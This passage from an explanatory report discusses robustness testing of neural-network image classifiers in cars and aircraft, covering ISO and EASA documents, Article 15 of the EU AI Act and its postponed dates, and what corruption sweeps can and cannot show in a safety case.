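*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) applies this scheme to the weaknesses of neural networks in self-driving cars. It concludes that existing standards don't fully cover these weaknesses, and notes that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions neural networks. Its own analysis also has a gap, because the only hazard it rates under "lack of robustness" is an attack with crafted inputs. Bad weather falls under "lack of generalization", and a dirty lens or a faulty sensor has no obvious place.

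| Document | Date | Relevance to degraded pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Engineers identify conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour and test the system in them |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | December 2024 | Extends vehicle safety work to machine learning, including robustness tests |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | 2021 | Surveys ways to assess the robustness of neural networks |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | 2023 | Sets out how to use formal methods for that purpose |
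| EASA concept paper, issue 2 | 2024 | Guidance for aviation, including checks in adverse conditions across the stated operating range |

Pavlitska and colleagues' table wrongly dates both ISO/PAS 8800 and the 24029 report to 2022. A PAS is a publicly available specification, a preliminary form of standard, and a TR is a technical report that contains no requirements. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published a first formal proposal on trustworthy AI for consultation in November 2025. All of these documents leave the manufacturer to choose and justify the conditions and limits, and none sets a general pass mark such as "85% accuracy at severity 3".

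The European Union's AI Act is no more specific. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). The European Commission's *Article 15* summary adds that providers must declare the system's accuracy and the measures they used in the instructions for use. Accuracy on clean images alone would not tell a buyer how the classifier performs in fog. The article leaves benchmarks and measurement methods to later work, which the Commission is supposed to encourage. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal shortcomings in these provisions in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

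Article 15's duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply in late 2026, because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 had postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The delay was partly meant to give companies the technical standards before the duties begin. Article 15 also doesn't apply directly to most cars and aircraft, because the Act leaves those to their own safety laws, which lawmakers must bring into line with the Act over time.

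### How much weight a sweep can carry

Sweeps are cheap to run. Ceccarelli and Secci's 130 configurations, applied to 480 photographs, make 62,400 test pictures for each one-camera detector, without anyone having to drive through ice. A team can repeat a sweep after every software update, with exactly the same photographs and damage, and see which answers have become worse. It can't repeat a road test in fog this exactly, because real fog varies. A sweep can also cover conditions that are too rare to wait for or too dangerous to drive in.

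A failure is usually more informative than a pass. Suppose the safety case includes the claim that a system recognises pedestrians whenever the lens is within its focus tolerance. If the system misses a pedestrian in the sweep at half that tolerance, an engineer can set up the same scene, defocus the real lens by that amount and take the picture. If the system misses the pedestrian again, the engineer has shown that the claim is false without needing a weighting or probability model, because the claim covers every condition within the tolerance, however rare.

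A pass supports the safety claim only as far as the test's premises hold, and a large number of test pictures can hide weak premises. Millions of altered pictures from one city don't show how well the classifier works in another. A classifier trained on the same corruptions used in the test can get an excellent score and still fail on an unfamiliar fault. Readers may also take "robust to blur" to cover motion blur at night, even though the sweep used Gaussian blur on sunny photographs. A safety case should therefore state the result narrowly and specify the pictures, the simulation, the range of corruption strengths and the software version.

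Sweeps can also help set operating limits. If accuracy stays above the required level up to a blur of 3 pixels and drops sharply after that, the engineer can have the system slow down or hand over control at 2 pixels. For the safety case, engineers then have to show that the system measures blur correctly on the road and reacts in time, which they can test with the real camera. They no longer have to claim that the classifier works in heavy blur.
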